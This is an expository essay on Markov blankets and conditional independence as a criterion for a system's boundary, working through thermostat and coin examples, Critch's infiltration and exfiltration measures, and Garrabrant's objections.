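# Conditional independence between internal and external states as a criterion for the boundary of an AI system

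## Internal states, external states and the boundary between them

Conditional independence between internal and external states is a criterion for deciding which parts of the world belong to a system and which belong to its surroundings. Neuroscientists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have worked with versions of it, usually under the name "Markov blanket". It suits cases where nobody has labelled the parts in advance. Suppose an engineer has a log of thousands of quantities recorded every second in a building, but the column headings are missing. Some columns belong to a thermostat, others to the air, the pipes, the weather and the residents. She can apply the criterion to any group of columns. The group has a boundary if, given its sensory input and its actions, its internal state is independent of the rest of the world.

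The test divides the world into four parts. The internal state, V, is everything inside the system that is neither sensory input nor action. In an electronic thermostat, this is the target temperature in memory and the logic that compares it with the current reading. The sensory state, P, is the part of the boundary that the outside mainly sets, here the reading of the temperature probe. The active state, A, is the part that the inside mainly sets, here the position of the switch that runs the heater. Everything else is the external state, E, which includes the air, heater, walls, weather and people.

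P and A together make up the boundary, which is a set of variables and need not be a surface. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a proposal for AI alignment, Andrew Critch (2022) likewise says that the four parts need not occupy distinct regions of space. If a resident can change the thermostat's target by turning a dial, P has to include the position of the dial along with the probe. Otherwise, the outside influences V by a route that the boundary does not contain.

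### Dependence in bits

Two variables X and Y are independent given a third, Z, if p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) p(y | z) for all values x and y and every z with non-zero probability. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) treats this as the probabilistic version of irrelevance: if an observer already knows Z, learning Y doesn't change what they should expect of X. These probabilities come from a world distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible histories of the world, so whether X and Y are independent given Z can depend on which distribution is used.

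The definition only gives a yes or a no. Information theory supplies an amount. The entropy of X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures an observer's average uncertainty about X in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, zero for a certainty. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears when the observer learns Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

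Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who knows Z from the start:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z.

A thermostat without its switch gives a simple numerical example. The room (E) is cold or warm with equal probability. The probe (P) reads the room correctly 90% of the time. A memory cell (V) stores the probe's reading correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the room. The cell therefore agrees with the room with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An 82/18 split has an entropy of 0.68 bits, so I(V;E) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits, and the internal and external states are dependent. When the probe reads "cold", the room is cold in 90% of cases, the cell holds "cold" in 90%, and both are true in 81%, which is the product of the two probabilities. The same calculation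 applies when the probe reads "warm", so the cell and the room are independent given P, and I(V;E|P) = 0.

Suppose a fault lets cold air disturb the circuit, so that the cell takes its value directly from the room half the time and copies the probe as before the other half. The uncertainty about the cell is still 0.47 bits given the reading alone, but it is 0.36 bits given both the reading and the room. I(V;E|P) is therefore now about 0.11 bits, which measures the room's influence on the cell that bypasses the probe.

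### Causal graphs and the collider

A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which others, which probabilities alone do not. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. If the arrows never form a loop, the joint distribution is the product of one conditional distribution per variable, each conditioned only on that variable's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The graph and these conditional distributions together form a Bayesian network.

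A thermostat seems to break the rule against loops, since the room affects the probe, the probe affects the logic, the logic affects the switch, and the switch affects the room. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, describe the usual remedy of giving every variable a time index. The room at one moment then affects the probe at the next, and the loop becomes a graph that only runs forward in time. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's proposal, starts with three parallel chains for a person, the person's boundary and the environment, each influencing its own future. It then adds arrows between neighbouring chains. For example, light from the environment acts on the eyes, and the eyes act on the brain.

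A boundary depends on which arrows are absent. In Critch's version, no arrow runs from E at one step to V or A at the next, and none runs from V to P or E. Any other arrows may be present.

In such a graph, the way the arrows meet along the paths between two variables determines whether the variables are dependent. In a chain, X → Z → Y, X and Y are normally dependent but become independent once Z is known. The room, probe and memory cell form a chain. The same holds for a common cause, X ← Z → Y. For example, two flats in one street tend to be cold on the same days because of the weather, but once the weather is known, the temperature of one flat may not help predict the temperature of the other.

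In a collider, X → Z ← Y, conditioning on Z can make X and Y dependent even if they were independent before. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a lamp lights when they match. The coins are independent, so I(X;Y) = 0. Once an observer has seen whether the lamp is lit, either coin determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 1 bit. Neither coin influences the other; the dependence comes entirely from conditioning on their common effect. If the observer sees only a second lamp that copies the first correctly nine times in ten, the conditional mutual information is still 0.53 bits. *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2000), Judea Pearl's website, gives the common names for this phenomenon, Berkson's paradox and "explaining away", and states the rule that conditioning on any descendant of a collider also opens the path.

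In a room with a thermostat, the heater and the weather both affect the temperature, so anyone who finds the room cold after the heater has run all night will infer a hard frost. The temperature is a collider, meaning a common effect of two causes, and conditioning on the probe's reading of it can also make the heater and the weather dependent. More generally, when a system acts on its surroundings and then senses the result, its sensory state reflects both its earlier actions and outside causes. Conditioning on that state can therefore create dependence between internal and external states as well as remove it.

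Pearl, Geiger and Verma combine the three patterns into a single test, d-separation. A set Z separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. A node that is the middle of a chain or a common cause blocks its path when it is in Z. A collider blocks its path when neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. Pearl and colleagues report that every independence found this way holds in every distribution that fits the graph.

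Separation in the graph guarantees independence in the data, but two variables can also be independent when an arrow connects them. Each coin is a cause of the lamp, yet the lamp is lit half the time whichever way the first coin falls, so the lamp is independent of that coin. Anyone looking for boundaries in data therefore cannot treat independence as proof that an arrow is missing.

### Markov blankets, minimal and otherwise

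A Markov blanket of a variable X is a set of other variables such that, given their values, X is independent of all the remaining variables. Pearl introduced the term in his 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. In a Bayesian network, the parents of X, its children, and the children's other parents form a Markov blanket of X.

Pearl and colleagues illustrate the recipe with a five-node graph, relabelled here with household examples. A cold front affects whether the heater runs and whether the window is shut, the heater and window together determine the room's temperature, and the temperature determines the probe's reading. The heater's blanket consists of the front (its parent), the temperature (its child) and the window (the child's other parent). The window is included because the temperature is a collider, so someone who knew only the front and the temperature could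 still learn about the heater by looking at the window. The probe's reading is not in the blanket because it adds nothing once the temperature is known.

A Markov blanket can contain unnecessary variables, since adding variables to a blanket produces another blanket, up to the trivial case of every other variable. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives an example of a variable with one blanket of four variables and another made of three of those four. A blanket is minimal if no variable can be removed without losing the independence. Pearl calls a minimal blanket a "Markov boundary", a term that does not refer to a physical edge. Usage varies, however. Bruineberg and colleagues use "Markov blanket" only for the minimal set, while Pearl and colleagues warn that the blanket constructed from the graph may contain more variables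 than it needs.

Minimal blankets need not be unique either. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) restates Pearl's theorem that each variable has exactly one minimal blanket if the distribution satisfies the intersection property. This property holds when every combination of values has positive probability, but it can fail when some variables are exactly determined by others. If the thermostat has two probes that always show the same number, either one alone screens the memory cell from the room, and there is no statistical reason to prefer one to the other. This matters in practice because digital systems contain many exact copies.

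We therefore learn very little about a system from the existence of a blanket, because every variable has one. Bruineberg and colleagues make a related point using a network of twenty variables. They pick one node as "internal" and find a blanket of six around it, then pick a different node and find a different blanket. The formalism gives no reason to prefer either choice, and the blanket is defined only after somebody has decided what is inside. This limits what the engineer with the unlabelled log can do with the criterion. She can use it to reject a division, but she needs a further reason to propose that division in the first place, and another to prefer it among the many that pass.

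### From a statistical tool to living things and AI

Pearl used Markov blankets to simplify calculations. To estimate one unknown in a large network, a statistician can ignore everything outside its blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues show that in the twenty-variable network, this reduces an average over seventeen other unknowns to an average over six.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, proposed that a living thing has a Markov blanket between its internal states and the world, with the surface of a cell as his example. He argued that a candle flame cannot have one, because the movement of gas molecules destroys any pattern of interactions at its surface almost at once. He also split the blanket into sensory and active states, which Pearl's definition does not do. Kirchhoff and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, describe the blanket as a boundary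 "in a statistical sense", and Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, extends the idea to anything one can tell apart from something else. That monograph writes the external, sensory, active and internal states as η, s, a and μ.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that the word "blanket" has changed its meaning. A "Pearl blanket" is a property of a statistician's model, whereas a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a feature of the world, and moving from the first to the second requires assumptions beyond the mathematics. Their evidence includes the simulation of interacting particles in Friston's 2013 paper. Friston first labels the eight most densely coupled particles internal and only then traces a blanket around them. He also counts electrochemical influences but leaves out the Newtonian forces between the same particles, and Bruineberg and colleagues find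 no justification for this choice. The objection seems right, but it still allows a modest use of the criterion, in which the researcher states the variables and the distribution openly and claims independence only relative to them. Whether physical systems have such blankets at all is a separate dispute.

Friston's larger thesis, the free energy principle, concerns systems that have a Markov blanket and a steady state (a probability distribution that the dynamics leave unchanged). It holds that the internal and active states of such a system will appear to minimise variational free energy, an upper bound on how improbable the system's own states are. On this view, the internal states can be described as encoding probabilistic beliefs about external states with which they never interact directly.

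Critch keeps the four-way split but builds on Pearl's causal graphs instead of the free energy principle. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that organisms minimise free energy, partly because many of them settle for what is good enough. He calls the four parts viscera (V), passive boundary (P), active boundary (A) and environment (E). He also requires that the viscera and the boundary together carry out a decision-making process that keeps the whole arrangement in existence, which goes well beyond conditional independence.

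Critch believes a better notion of boundary would help with several problems in AI safety. One is containment, which means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through a few specified output channels. In the unrolled graph, this requires that no arrow run directly from V to E. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* applies the idea in the other direction, to protect people, and treats harm as outside influence that reaches a person's inside without passing through their boundary. It also notes that every human boundary leaks, since airborne viruses get in and brain waves get out. Critch allows for such leaks by calling his boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket", and he measures the approximation in bits.

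## Measuring leakage across the boundary

Thermostats, cells and computers all have imperfect boundaries, so Critch measures how many bits leak instead of requiring that none do. Infiltration is information that enters without passing through the sensory state, and exfiltration is information that leaves without passing through the active state. He defines both on a model of the whole world, and some of the modelling choices greatly affect the numbers.

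### Splitting the state of the world

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. W is the complete state of the world at one moment. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, W′, given W. Applying this function repeatedly from an initial distribution produces the world distribution, which Critch writes φ. He knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics but doesn't think this makes the concept useless.

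He then splits W into an internal state V, a boundary state B and an external state E, and splits B into A and P. Each split has to be bijective, meaning that every state of the world corresponds to exactly one combination of V, A, P and E, and every combination to exactly one state. Suppose a toy world contains only a memory bit, a switch, a probe reading and a room temperature, each with two possible values. This world has sixteen states, matched by sixteen combinations. Requiring a bijection rules out two mistakes. If an engineer forgets the switch, pairs of different world states share one description. If she enters the probe reading under both P and E, half of the combinations describe no possible world, because their two entries for the reading contradict each other.

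The four variables in this scheme are complete descriptions. V covers every physical detail of the thermostat's circuit, and E covers every physical detail of everything else. Critch says he may later consider compressed versions that an organism could hold in its own mind, but his definitions do not use them. Anyone who takes measurements will have to work with far fewer details.

Critch's diagram leaves out only four of the sixteen possible arrows from one step to the next, the ones that bypass the boundary: E to V′, E to A′, V to P′ and V to E′. The ban on arrows from E to A′ is less obvious than the ban on arrows from E to V′. A resident who forces the heater's switch by hand sets the thermostat's action from outside without going through its probe. Under Critch's definition this is a leak, even though she hasn't touched the thermostat's memory or logic. A leak from V to P′ occurs when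 the circuit gives off heat and warms the probe next to it. The thermostat may still affect its own probe through the heater, since an arrow from A to P′ is allowed.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

The two quantities measure how far the world departs from this diagram:

Infiltration = Agg I((V′,A′); E | V,A,P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′,E′); V | A,P,E)

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the values from all time steps into one number. The first formula measures infiltration. If an observer knows everything about the system at this moment, including its sensory input, and wants to predict its internal state and action at the next, infiltration is the number of bits by which also learning the state of the outside world would reduce her uncertainty. It is zero if P already carries all the information relevant to that prediction. For exfiltration, the observer knows the state of the outside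 world and the boundary and wants to predict the next state of the outside world and the sensors. Exfiltration is the number of bits by which her uncertainty would fall if she also learned the system's internal state.

The formulas treat V′ and A′ as a pair, and checking the two variables separately can miss infiltration. Suppose V′ is a fresh random bit and A′ is the same bit, except that it flips whenever a coin outside the system shows heads. Neither variable alone carries any information about the coin, but together they reveal it completely, so the infiltration is 1 bit.

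Critch leaves the choice of aggregation open and suggests an average, a discounted average or a maximum. These can give very different results for the same system. If a system is sealed for 999 steps and leaks 1 bit at the thousandth, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. Under a discounted average, the leak counts for less the later it comes. A maximum seems better if the concern is a single bad leak, but it can still miss rare leaks, because conditional mutual information is itself an average over the values of the variables the observer knows. Suppose a 1-bit channel opens only when V contains a certain password, which happens with probability one in a million. The channel then contributes a millionth of a bit at every step, and taking the maximum over time doesn't change that. Rare leaks show up only if someone examines each value of V separately.

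Critch calls an information boundary perfect when both quantities are zero. This condition limits how the next state can arise from the present one, but it does not by itself make V and E independent at a single moment. A commenter under *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* argues that Critch's construction isn't a Markov blanket at all, because he cares about approximate information boundaries instead of exact independence. That is a fair point about terminology, though Critch's own label includes the word "approximate". He adds to the older concept a scale on which a boundary can be better or worse.

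### A side channel in numbers

A small system shows how the scale behaves. At every step, E is a fresh toss of a fair coin. The probe records the coin, so P′ = E, and the action repeats the memory, so A′ = V. The memory is supposed to copy the probe, but with probability q it copies the coin directly instead. So q is the strength of a side channel that bypasses the probe.

A′ adds nothing to infiltration, because an observer who knows V already knows A′, so only V′ remains to be considered. The probe shows the previous toss, which is independent of the present one, so the coin is still fair for an observer who knows only V, A and P. V′ can differ from P only if the side channel is active and the coin differs from the probe. She assigns this probability q/2, so her uncertainty about V′ is H(q/2), where H(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x.

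Now let her see the coin as well. Half the time it agrees with the probe, and V′ is certain whichever source the memory copies. The other half of the time it disagrees, and her uncertainty is H(q). On average, she is left with H(q)/2, and so

Infiltration = H(q/2) − H(q)/2

| Strength of the side channel, q | Uncertainty without seeing E (bits) | Uncertainty after seeing E (bits) | Infiltration (bits) |
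|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a weak channel, infiltration is close to q/2 bits. q/2 is also the share of steps in which the memory's value differs from the one the probe would have given it, or one step in twenty at q = 0.1. Most of the observer's uncertainty at this setting comes from not knowing which source the memory copied. Seeing the coin doesn't settle that, so this uncertainty doesn't count as infiltration. Noise inside the system can therefore make V′ hard to predict without any leak. If every variable starts as an independent fair coin, infiltration is the same at each step, so its average and maximum are equal.

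Exfiltration is zero at every q, since V has no effect on the coin or the probe. It becomes positive if the outside world includes a logbook that is supposed to record the system's action but, with probability r > 0, copies the memory directly instead. With q set to zero, the calculation is the same as before with the two sides exchanged, and the exfiltration is H(r/2) − H(r)/2.

The result depends on the length of a time step. Suppose q is zero again, so that the system is perfectly sealed, but the engineer logs it only at every second step. The coin reaches the probe at the first step and the memory at the second, so her log misses the probe reading in between. V, A and P in one row don't help her predict V in the next row, but E determines it exactly. She therefore measures 1 bit of infiltration per row, as much as for a system whose memory doesn't use its probe at all. Critch remarks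 that future work could add a parameter for the resolution of time steps, but he doesn't consider it crucial. It may not be crucial for the definition, but it plainly is for measuring infiltration, because a sealed system logged too infrequently gives the same measurement as an open one.

The opposite error is also possible. If the coin always showed the same face, the probe would always match it, and the infiltration would be zero even with the side channel fully open. Infiltration therefore depends on the world distribution as well as the system's wiring.

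### Decision rules and their least possible error

Infiltration has a second interpretation, as a limit on how well anyone can describe the system as making its own decisions. Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes the current V, A and P and returns a probability distribution over V′ and A′. The outside counterpart is a situation rule, which takes A, P and E and returns a distribution over P′ and E′. One of Critch's example decision rules uses Bayesian updating to revise the system's beliefs in light of V and P, stores the result in V′, and picks an action at random from those that come close to maximising expected utility. He thinks a rule that settles for a good enough action would be more realistic.

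Decision rules leave out E, but the true transition probabilities may depend on it. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* therefore introduces a description error, which is zero exactly when the rule agrees with the true transition. The error does not depend on how well the system decides. For example, a thermostat with crossed wires, which heats a hot room and leaves a cold one alone, can have a decision rule with no description error.

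One of the two error measures Critch suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the true distribution is p and the prediction is r, the KL divergence is the sum of p log₂(p/r) over all outcomes. It is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same. Critch concludes that if a decision rule has no error at any time, infiltration must be zero. With the KL measure, the relation between error and infiltration becomes an equation.

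To derive it, let p stand for the true probabilities at one time step and r for the decision rule. The rule's average error is the expected value of

log₂ [ p(V′,A′ | V,A,P,E) / r(V′,A′ | V,A,P) ]

Now multiply and divide inside the logarithm by p(V′,A′ | V,A,P), which is the best possible prediction for someone who doesn't know E. The expression splits into a sum:

log₂ [ p(V′,A′ | V,A,P,E) / p(V′,A′ | V,A,P) ] + log₂ [ p(V′,A′ | V,A,P) / r(V′,A′ | V,A,P) ]

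The expected value of the first term is I((V′,A′); E | V,A,P), which is the infiltration at that step. The expected value of the second is the average KL divergence between the best prediction without E and the rule's own prediction. Therefore

average error = infiltration + the rule's own misfit

The misfit can't be negative, and it is zero if the rule makes the best prediction available without E. So infiltration is the smallest error any decision rule can achieve, no matter how complex it is or how much data went into it.

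The sum holds in the coin system with q = 0.1. The best rule assigns probability 0.95 to V′ equaling P, and its error equals the infiltration, 0.052 bits. Suppose the engineer has read that the memory copies the probe 90% of the time and uses 0.9 instead, forgetting that a direct copy of the coin also agrees with the probe half the time. Her misfit is 0.024 bits, so her total error is 0.076 bits. If she trusts the wiring diagram and predicts that V′ will always equal P, her error is infinite, because KL divergence is infinite when a rule assigns zero probability to an event that can happen.

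Critch's other suggested measure, the average Wasserstein distance, avoids that. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that has to be shifted to turn one into the other. It requires a notion of distance between states, which he says exists in many applications. If the two values of the memory are one unit apart, the rule "V′ always equals P" has an error of only 0.05. But a Wasserstein distance isn't a number of bits, and the equation above doesn't hold for it.

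Infiltration is the least error possible at a single step, and the rule that achieves it may change from step to step. For example, if the outside coin is fair in winter and biased in summer, the side channel delivers heads more often in one season than in the other, so the best prediction of V′ from P changes with the season. A single rule for the whole year will then have some misfit in at least one season, on top of the infiltration.

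The same derivation works for situation rules with the two sides exchanged, and exfiltration is the least error that any of them can reach.

### Rules that have to stay true

The definition so far allows a system to have a good boundary today and dissolve tomorrow. Critch wants to define living systems, so he also requires the system's decisions to keep the whole arrangement in existence. The arrangement includes this requirement, which makes the definition circular. Critch acknowledges this and compares it to a fixed point, a value that a function maps to itself.

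Critch makes this precise by adding up the description error of one decision rule over a stretch of time. If the total is small, the rule is a "good fit" for that stretch. A good fit implies that infiltration stayed low throughout and that the system did nothing to make the rule false. A thermostat that runs its heater until the circuit melts stops following any such rule at that point, and its error from then on is large. A good fit therefore means, in Critch's words, that the system "makes sufficiently self-preserving choices".

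A good situation rule correspondingly requires that exfiltration stay low and that the surroundings not destroy the conditions under which the rule holds. Critch suggests that this could define having a niche. An organism then survives only if both rules remain valid. He cares about self-perpetuation because systems that make decisions to keep themselves going tend to last longer, so we find more of them in the world.

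As a definition of life, this seems too generous. The inside of a stone changes little from one minute to the next, and heat and water reach it through its surface. The rule "stay as you are, apart from what the surface lets in" would fit the stone very well for a thousand years. This counts as a decision rule, because a decision rule only has to take the right inputs and return the right outputs. A good fit also doesn't show whether a system protected its boundary or was never threatened. The requirement does exclude systems that wreck themselves, whereas the two leakage measures alone would exclude them only after the damage occurred.

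Some organisms open their boundaries on purpose. Critch discusses two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule includes opening up to Bailey. If Alex does this while letting Bailey's rule keep operating, and Bailey's rule also leads to opening, then the exchange crosses a boundary without violating it, because each organism followed its own rule.

The number of bits doesn't show this distinction. A stretch of 1,000 DNA letters, each equally likely to be any of the four, contains 2,000 bits. If it enters Alex directly from outside, it adds 2,000 bits of infiltration, whether a willing partner or a virus delivered it. By the equation above, it adds at least as much to the description error, even if Alex's rule provided for the opening, because the rule couldn't predict which letters would arrive. Tolerance for willing exchange therefore fits better with a long-term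 average than with a maximum. Testing whether Alex's rule continued to operate also doesn't settle cases of deception, because a predator that imitates the right chemical signal works through the sensory state and lets its victim's rule run as usual.

Critch also hypothesizes that colonies of living systems will tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. He labels this speculation, although he thinks "there's a theorem here". He argues that very different parties can share the concepts of mutual information and causation, so they should find it easier to agree on a norm stated in those terms than on one that depends on somebody's particular tastes. The argument has some force, but two parties who assign different probabilities to the same events will also compute different amounts of infiltration, so the concept is less neutral than it looks.

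### Why not minimise free energy?

Critch noticed only after his second draft how closely his scheme resembles the one in a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. The textbook has nearly the same four-part diagram and also applies it to communities. In the textbook, the system inside the boundary is supposed to minimise free energy, whereas Critch requires only that some decision rule keeps fitting the system.

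*«Boundaries», Part 3a* points out that many organisms settle for what is good enough, and gives two further reasons for rejecting free-energy minimisation. One is that it overlooks bargaining. Organisms can reach agreements that save energy, then spend the savings on other goals, however idiosyncratic. This objection is hard to assess because it seems to concern energy in the ordinary sense. Variational free energy is a quantity of information, and an animal can reduce it while burning many calories.

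Critch's other, more fundamental reason is that he doubts organisms exist because they minimise surprise to their models of the world. He thinks it more likely that they exist because they tend to perpetuate their own functioning as decision-makers. An organism can do this without minimising surprise. A young animal exploring unfamiliar ground, for example, may be surprised all day and still follow the same decision rule in the evening. Description error measures how much the animal surprises someone who predicts it, so it can be low even when the animal's own predictions are poor. Critch's account is therefore less ambitious than the surprise-minimisation account, because it doesn't imply that V encodes beliefs about E and doesn't have to argue that it does.

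### Garrabrant's objections

The most detailed criticism of the proposal came from Scott Garrabrant, a sympathetic reader who had earlier developed Cartesian frames, which describe a world as the joint result of an agent's choices and its environment's state. He agreed with Critch that a boundary is whatever screens off the inside from the outside. He also credited the post with correcting his mistake of treating the screening as symmetric, so that inside and outside could be swapped. He saw from the directed arrows how much that left out.

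He disagreed about what a boundary belongs to. In Critch's scheme, B is a third thing between V and E. Garrabrant prefers to regard it as part of the agent and part of the environment at once, so that the boundary is where the two intersect. He works this out in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) with continuous functions on a plane. The agent's state is a function on a closed region, and the environment's state is a function on everything outside the region, including the edge. The two must agree along the edge, so they can't vary freely. Once the values on the edge are fixed, however, any permitted inside goes with any permitted outside:

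S = the union, over all edge states f, of (A given f) × (E given f)

In this formula, S is the set of possible worlds, and A and E are the states of the agent and the environment, each including the boundary. The independence concerns which states are possible together, not their probabilities. Garrabrant's picture is slightly more general than Critch's, in which every V can occur with every B, because it lets the possible interior states depend on the state of the boundary. The two differ little for measuring leakage, since both condition on the boundary.

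The division of the boundary into an active part, A, and a perceptive part, P, matters more. Garrabrant proposed defining A as the smallest part of the boundary that contains all information flowing out of the inside, and P as the smallest part that contains all information flowing in from the environment. Together they cover the boundary, but they may overlap. Critch replied that his definition already allows for mixed cases, because it assigns each feature to A or P according to which side primarily controls it. He suggested deciding this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that gives each contributor its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the contributors could join. Each feature would then belong to only A or only P. Garrabrant admitted that he had been responding to an older draft, but he still doubted that the categories were natural. He thought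 some parts of a boundary will seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither.

A simple case supports him. Suppose the lamp that lights when two coins match is part of the boundary, with one coin inside the system and the other outside. Only the two coins together carry any information about the lamp, so if control means information, each side's Shapley value is half a bit, and they tie. If the engineer assigns the lamp to A, it adds 1 bit of infiltration, because the outside coin determines the lamp's next state once she knows the inside one. If she assigns it to P, it adds 1 bit of exfiltration for the same reason. Either way, she records a leak, although nothing has bypassed the boundary. She can remove the leak by finding earlier variables that alone determine the lamp, such as an outgoing signal in A that carries the inside coin and an incoming signal in P that carries the outside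 one. But the system may not contain such variables, and Critch's method of sorting features can't supply them.

Garrabrant also objected to building the theory on physical nodes. Every division of objects, such as atoms, into those inside an agent and those outside it gives a way to factor the possible states of the world, but many factorizations correspond to no such division. He argues in *Boundaries vs Frames* that the more general approach of factoring states is necessary for genes, memes and algorithms, which have no fixed set of atoms, and even for a physical organism whose environment is predicting it. Critch touches on the same problem in discussing functional decision theory, in which an agent counts every part of the world that runs its algorithm as itself. He thinks the theory only moves the question of where to draw boundaries from physical space to the space of algorithms.

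In his reply under *Boundaries vs Frames*, Critch wrote that he wants his concept to cover social boundaries too. He claims that these are hard to express in terms of particles but often show up as Markov blankets in a more abstract space. He proposed saying "boundary part" when someone divides up objects and "boundary factor" when someone factors the state space as V × B × E. Garrabrant agreed completely. Critch's formal definition already described a boundary factor, because it obtains V, A, P and E from functions of the whole world state. In principle, such a function can follow a moving animal by selecting whichever atoms make up the animal at the time.

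It is less clear what these functions should return when there is no animal. A commenter under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked how the theory would describe a baby that grows inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually, or a dying person who loses them over years. The bijection gives V a value in every state of the world, including those before the baby's conception, but the definition doesn't specify what that value should be. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a peer commentary on the Markov-blanket debate, argues that even a healthy adult organism poses this difficulty. Living systems, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries, so the commentary concludes that organisms don't have stable Markov blankets. Critch's requirement that the system perpetuate its boundary allows the material to be replaced, but it assumes that the same four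 functions still pick out the right things afterwards. They may not do so after a cell divides in two.

Garrabrant's last objection concerns time. He distrusts any model in which agents persist along a single predefined timeline, and he considers this especially risky for boundaries because he thinks time, too, is mostly about screening-off. He has no replacement to offer. His own framework, finite factored sets, can't yet represent the direction of information flow, which is the part of Critch's proposal he most admired. He therefore accepts simple notions of time as long as they produce something useful. His one concrete suggestion is to count the history of an agent's development as part of its boundary. For example, if a manufacturer sets a thermostat's target temperature to suit the local climate, the thermostat's memory carries information about the weather outside that didn't arrive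 through the probe's present reading or leave through the switch's present position.

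## Independence at one moment, over one step and over a whole history

The condition that internal and external states are independent given the boundary can apply to a system at a single moment, over the step from one moment to the next, or over its whole history. A system can meet one version of the condition and fail another. For example, a thermostat's preset target contains information about the climate, and whether this counts against the thermostat's boundary depends on which version is used.

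The same-time condition takes all four variables at the same moment:

I(V;E|P,A) = 0

Friston's steady-state version of the free energy principle uses this form. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* writes it as p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b), where b stands for the sensory and active states together. A recent review, *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), still defines the blanket this way. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) explain in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* why the probabilities have to come from a steady state. If the distribution kept changing, the independence might hold only for an instant, and the "thing" inside the blanket would then exist only for that instant.

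The one-step condition is Critch's, and it sets infiltration and exfiltration to zero:

I((V′,A′);E|V,A,P) = 0 and I((P′,E′);V|A,P,E) = 0

Fagan's *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) uses essentially the same pair of equations for an agent and an environment that interact only through "ports". Fagan calls the ports a Markov blanket, so the term now refers to two different conditions.

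For the whole-history condition, let V* stand for the sequence of all internal states from the first moment to the last, and define E*, P* and A* in the same way. The condition is

I(V*;E*|P*,A*) = 0

Recent path-based versions of the free energy principle use independence over whole histories in continuous time, called paths. They usually condition on the initial states as well, which matters.

### A leak that leaves no trace at one moment

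The coin system, whose memory bypasses the probe with probability q, passes the same-time test even though it leaks at every step. When q is 1, the infiltration is 1 bit per step. But by the time a toss reaches the memory, a new toss has replaced it outside. The new toss is independent of the memory, the probe and the switch, so I(V;E|P,A) is zero for every value of q.

The same-time condition also doesn't show the direction of influence, because swapping V with E, or P with A, leaves the formula unchanged. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Causal blankets* that the condition can't establish a perception-action loop, in which the outside affects the inside through the senses and the inside affects the outside through actions. If an engineer finds that two columns of her log separate V from E at each moment, she still doesn't know which column is the sensor.

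### Ordinary memory

The converse example needs only one fixed bit. Suppose a house is equally likely to have a cellar or not. A system's sensor shows whether it does at the first moment and is blank from then on. The system stores the answer and never acts on it.

Infiltration is zero at every step. The sensor determines the memory's next value at the first step, and the memory's current value determines it afterwards, so the state of the house adds no information about that value. Exfiltration is zero because the memory has no effect on anything outside. But from the second moment on, the memory matches the house while the boundary is blank, so I(V;E|P,A) is 1 bit. The system fails the same-time condition even though its only information about the house arrived through its sensor.

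Together, the two examples prove that neither the same-time condition nor the one-step condition implies the other.

The memory example is an instance of a general limit. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(V;E) ≤ I(V;E,A,P) = I(V;A,P) + I(V;E|A,P)

The same-time condition sets the last term to zero, which leaves

I(V;E) ≤ I(V;A,P)

If a system satisfies the condition, its internal state can't share more information with the outside world than it shares with the boundary at that moment. In the cellar example, the internal state shares 1 bit with the outside world and none with the boundary, so the system fails the condition. The information shared with the boundary can't exceed the boundary's entropy, so a thermostat that satisfies the condition and has a two-valued probe and a two-valued switch could hold at most 2 bits about its house, however large its memory.

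Rosas and colleagues call this an information bottleneck and credit Nathaniel Virgo with noticing the problem first. Their example is an old memory that is not caused by any current sensation and does not cause any current action. The same-time condition rules out such memories, although they are an uncontroversial part of cognition. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) go further and argue that there is rarely reason to assume the same-time condition and often reason to assume the opposite.

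Parr, Da Costa and colleagues, who are proponents of the free energy principle, reply in *Memory and Markov Blankets* (2021). They note that people don't forget what they have seen when they close their eyes, and argue that the same-time condition describes only the steady state, which a system reaches after it has forgotten its starting point. Someone who has just heard a phone number isn't in that state. If an observer conditions on what the person heard, the probabilities take time to return to the steady state, and until they do, internal and external states can be dependent in ways that the present boundary doesn't explain.

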